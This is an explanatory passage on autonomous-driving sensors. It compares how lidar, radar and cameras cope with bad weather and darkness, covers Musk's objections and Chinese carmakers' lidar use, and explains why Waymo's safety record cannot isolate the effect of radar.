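Lidar and radar don't remove the problem entirely. Lidar's laser light also scatters in thick fog, dust and snow, so Jalopnik understates the effect on lidar when it writes that the conditions that trouble FSD's cameras have little effect on radar or lidar. Radio waves pass through fog, dust and snow more easily, but radar gives a much coarser picture. Lidar helps most in darkness because it supplies its own light, while cameras depend on whatever light there is. Yeniçağ reports that Musk named small, dark animals on grey asphalt as the biggest obstacle to driving at night.

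Like Waymo, most of the leading Chinese carmakers combine several kinds of sensor, according to 试驾备忘录, which also reports that they use lidar as a safety reserve and that cars costing around 100,000 yuan now have it. These companies build such systems despite Musk's objection that conflicting sensors confuse the software, but the article gives no crash figures for them.

Waymo's safety record can't be used to isolate the effect of radar, because its cars also differ from Teslas in their software, maps and service areas, and the company decides when and where they drive. Waymo's cars carry passengers with no human driver to warn when a sensor performs poorly, so the car itself has to slow down, stop or rely on another sensor.
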